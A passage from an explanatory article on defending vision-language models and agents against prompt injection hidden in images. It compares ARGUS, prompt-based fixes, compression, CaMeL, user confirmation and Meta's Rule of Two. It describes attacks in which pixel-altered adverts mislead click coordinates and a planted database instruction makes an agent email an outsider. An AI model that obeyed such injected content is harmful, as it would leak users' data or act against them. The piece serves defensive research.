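| Image editor that removes the text | 0.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 12,885 |
| Training against injections | 2.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 0 |
| ARGUS without the final check | 4.3 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 3 |
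| ARGUS | 0.1 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 3 |

Telling the model to ignore commands in the image made the attack succeed more often, perhaps because the warning drew attention to them. Steering accounted for most of ARGUS's protection, and the final check dealt with nearly all the remaining failures. The image editor did slightly better than ARGUS but took almost 13 seconds per picture.

The attack was weak, working only a quarter of the time on an undefended model. Lu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had no access to the model's weights, and they tested no images optimised against the classifiers. ARGUS requires access to the model's activations, so an operator who rents a closed model can't add it.

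### Seven quick fixes on commercial models

Chen and colleagues tried seven defences that an operator could add to a closed model. They reused the pictures from their tool-call attacks, which they had made against models without these defences. The table shows how often, in per cent, the pictures still produced the attacker's exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
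|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt: call tools only if the user's message asks | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

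For the last three, another model (GPT-5-mini) first transcribed the text in the image, and the VLM received the transcript along with the image.

No defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. Marking the extracted text as untrusted reduced the rate most consistently, yet the attack still worked 21% of the time on GPT-5.5. Shrinking the image was the best defence for GPT-5.5 but one of the worst for the other two, so an operator would have to test each model separately.

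The defences probably protect less well than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to them. Their search also picked each successful picture because it worked on one particular input, so almost any change to that input might have made some of the pictures fail.

### Planning before anyone reads the image

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, allows for the possibility that a model will be fooled and limits what happens next. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

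1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, handles untrusted material when the program calls for it and returns a value, such as an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy, such as sending email only to trusted addresses.

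The record passes from one value to the next. If the program computes z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

so an address copied out of a stranger's photograph remains untrusted wherever the program uses it.

Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attacker could still make the reading model return the wrong email address, and the program would then send a private document to that address. CaMeL added the record of sources and the policies to close this gap.

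*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting property, control-flow integrity, as the system acting only within a plan set by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch.

Suppose the buyer asks her assistant to email her brother the price and frame size of a bicycle on a sales page. The seller's photograph contains an attack that completely controls any model that reads it.

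| Step | What the system does | What the photograph can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planning model writes a program: open the page, read the price and size, email them to her brother | Nothing |
| Fetch | The interpreter opens the page and labels its contents as untrusted | Nothing |
| Read | The reading model returns a price and a size | Both values |
| Check | The interpreter confirms that the recipient comes from her own contacts and that the policy allows page contents in the email | Nothing |
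| Send | The email goes to her brother | The price and size he reads |

If the photograph contains an order to forward the inbox, the order fails because the reading model can't call tools and no step of the program opens the inbox. This holds whether the seller wrote the order legibly or hid it in altered pixels.

If she had asked the assistant to write to the seller at the address in the photograph, that address would have come from an untrusted source, so the interpreter would have blocked the email or asked her before sending it.

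A user who asks a harmful question about poison can set the plan himself. The planning model never receives his image, so the image can't weaken that model's refusals, but the reading model does receive it and can write a harmful answer without any tools.

### Agents that click, and agents that delegate

Planning in advance is harder when an assistant works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything the assistant might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on a benchmark of text-based tools.

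They report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence. A task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. Designs of this kind deliberately stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks, a trade that 11 researchers consider worthwhile, as Willison reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025).

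Images can still mislead such an agent about where to click. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dealing with cookie notices. In another attack, altered pixels in an advertisement made the reading model return misleading coordinates, and a second model that checked them didn't detect the problem. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack in which the plan was to upvote one forum post, but the reading model returned the location of another post's downvote button. A policy on sources doesn't help much here, because what a click does depends on what is at that spot on the screen.

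The separation can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them, and a third received a request to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to an outsider.

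The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Applying CaMeL to each agent therefore leaves a gap, but the benchmark's attacks seldom got through it.

### Confirmation and outward channels

When a check fails, a system can ask the user to approve the action. This works only if she reads the question, and people who face constant requests for approval tend to say yes to everything. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Asking for approval also doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because he would approve his own request.

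OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "watch mode", which is meant to pause the assistant on sensitive sites when the user looks away. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site soon after the launch in October 2025, and it didn't seem to switch on. He preferred the browser's logged-out mode, in which the assistant has no access to the user's accounts and so can't misuse them.

An operator can also restrict where data may go. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that an agent should not visit web addresses it has built itself. If applied to the images in an answer, that rule would have stopped EchoLeak, which hid the stolen details in an image's address. Broad limits leave gaps, though. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if software may send email at all, an injected instruction can put private data in a plausible message. CaMeL records where data came from, so the operator can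 block that message and still allow others.

### The Rule of Two

Meta combines such limits into a rule for designers. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

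An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. In Meta's example, the designer of an email assistant could let it read messages only from trusted senders (removing A), keep real data away from it (removing B), or let it send email only to trusted recipients or after approval (restricting C).

Willison liked the rule because his own three conditions cover only data theft, while property C includes actions such as deleting files. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can do damage without seeing any private data.

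Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, an assistant that browses the web and can delete the buyer's appointments has all three properties, because her calendar is a sensitive system. The rule therefore covers this assistant, but only if the designer remembers to count the calendar as a sensitive system.

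### A false answer can still reach the user

If the buyer asks for a summary of the sales page, a CaMeL-style program reads the page and displays the result, taking no action that a policy could block. The planning model never receives the summary, so it can't detect that the seller in effect wrote it. An assistant that only reads web pages and replies to the buyer also satisfies the Rule of Two, and Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

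Denying the photograph the authority to give orders doesn't help if it contains a false claim, as the text in the surgical clips did. CaMeL's record of sources could at least let an operator label a claim as coming from the seller's page, but checking whether the claim is true requires a source the seller doesn't control.

### Defences against both threats

| Defence | Against refusal bypass | Against output hijacking |
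|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The main defence, but optimised images weaken it | Little effect unless the output looks harmful |
| Content filter | Can catch a harmful request or answer | Misses ordinary links, recommendations and commands |
| Detector of harmful requests in the activations | Worked on five attacks that weren't adapted to it | Would probably miss an honest user's harmless request |
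| Noise and compression | May disrupt an optimised image | May disrupt an optimised image; uneven against legible text |
| Robust encoder | At best restores the model's ordinary refusals | Strong against small pixel changes, but not built to stop legible text |
| Instruction ranking | Helps if a higher-ranking rule forbids the answer | Makes attacks less likely to work, without a guarantee |
| ARGUS | Probably none, since it favours the user's instruction | Cut a simple attack from 25.1% to 0.1%; no adaptive test |
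| CaMeL | Little, since the user sets the plan | Blocks actions outside the plan, but lets false values through |
| User confirmation | None, since the attacker gives the approval | Stops actions that the user notices and understands |
| Limits on outward channels | None, since the attacker reads the answer himself | Can stop theft, but not deletion or false advice |
| Rule of Two | None, since a harmful answer needs no tools | Limits the worst actions, but not false answers |
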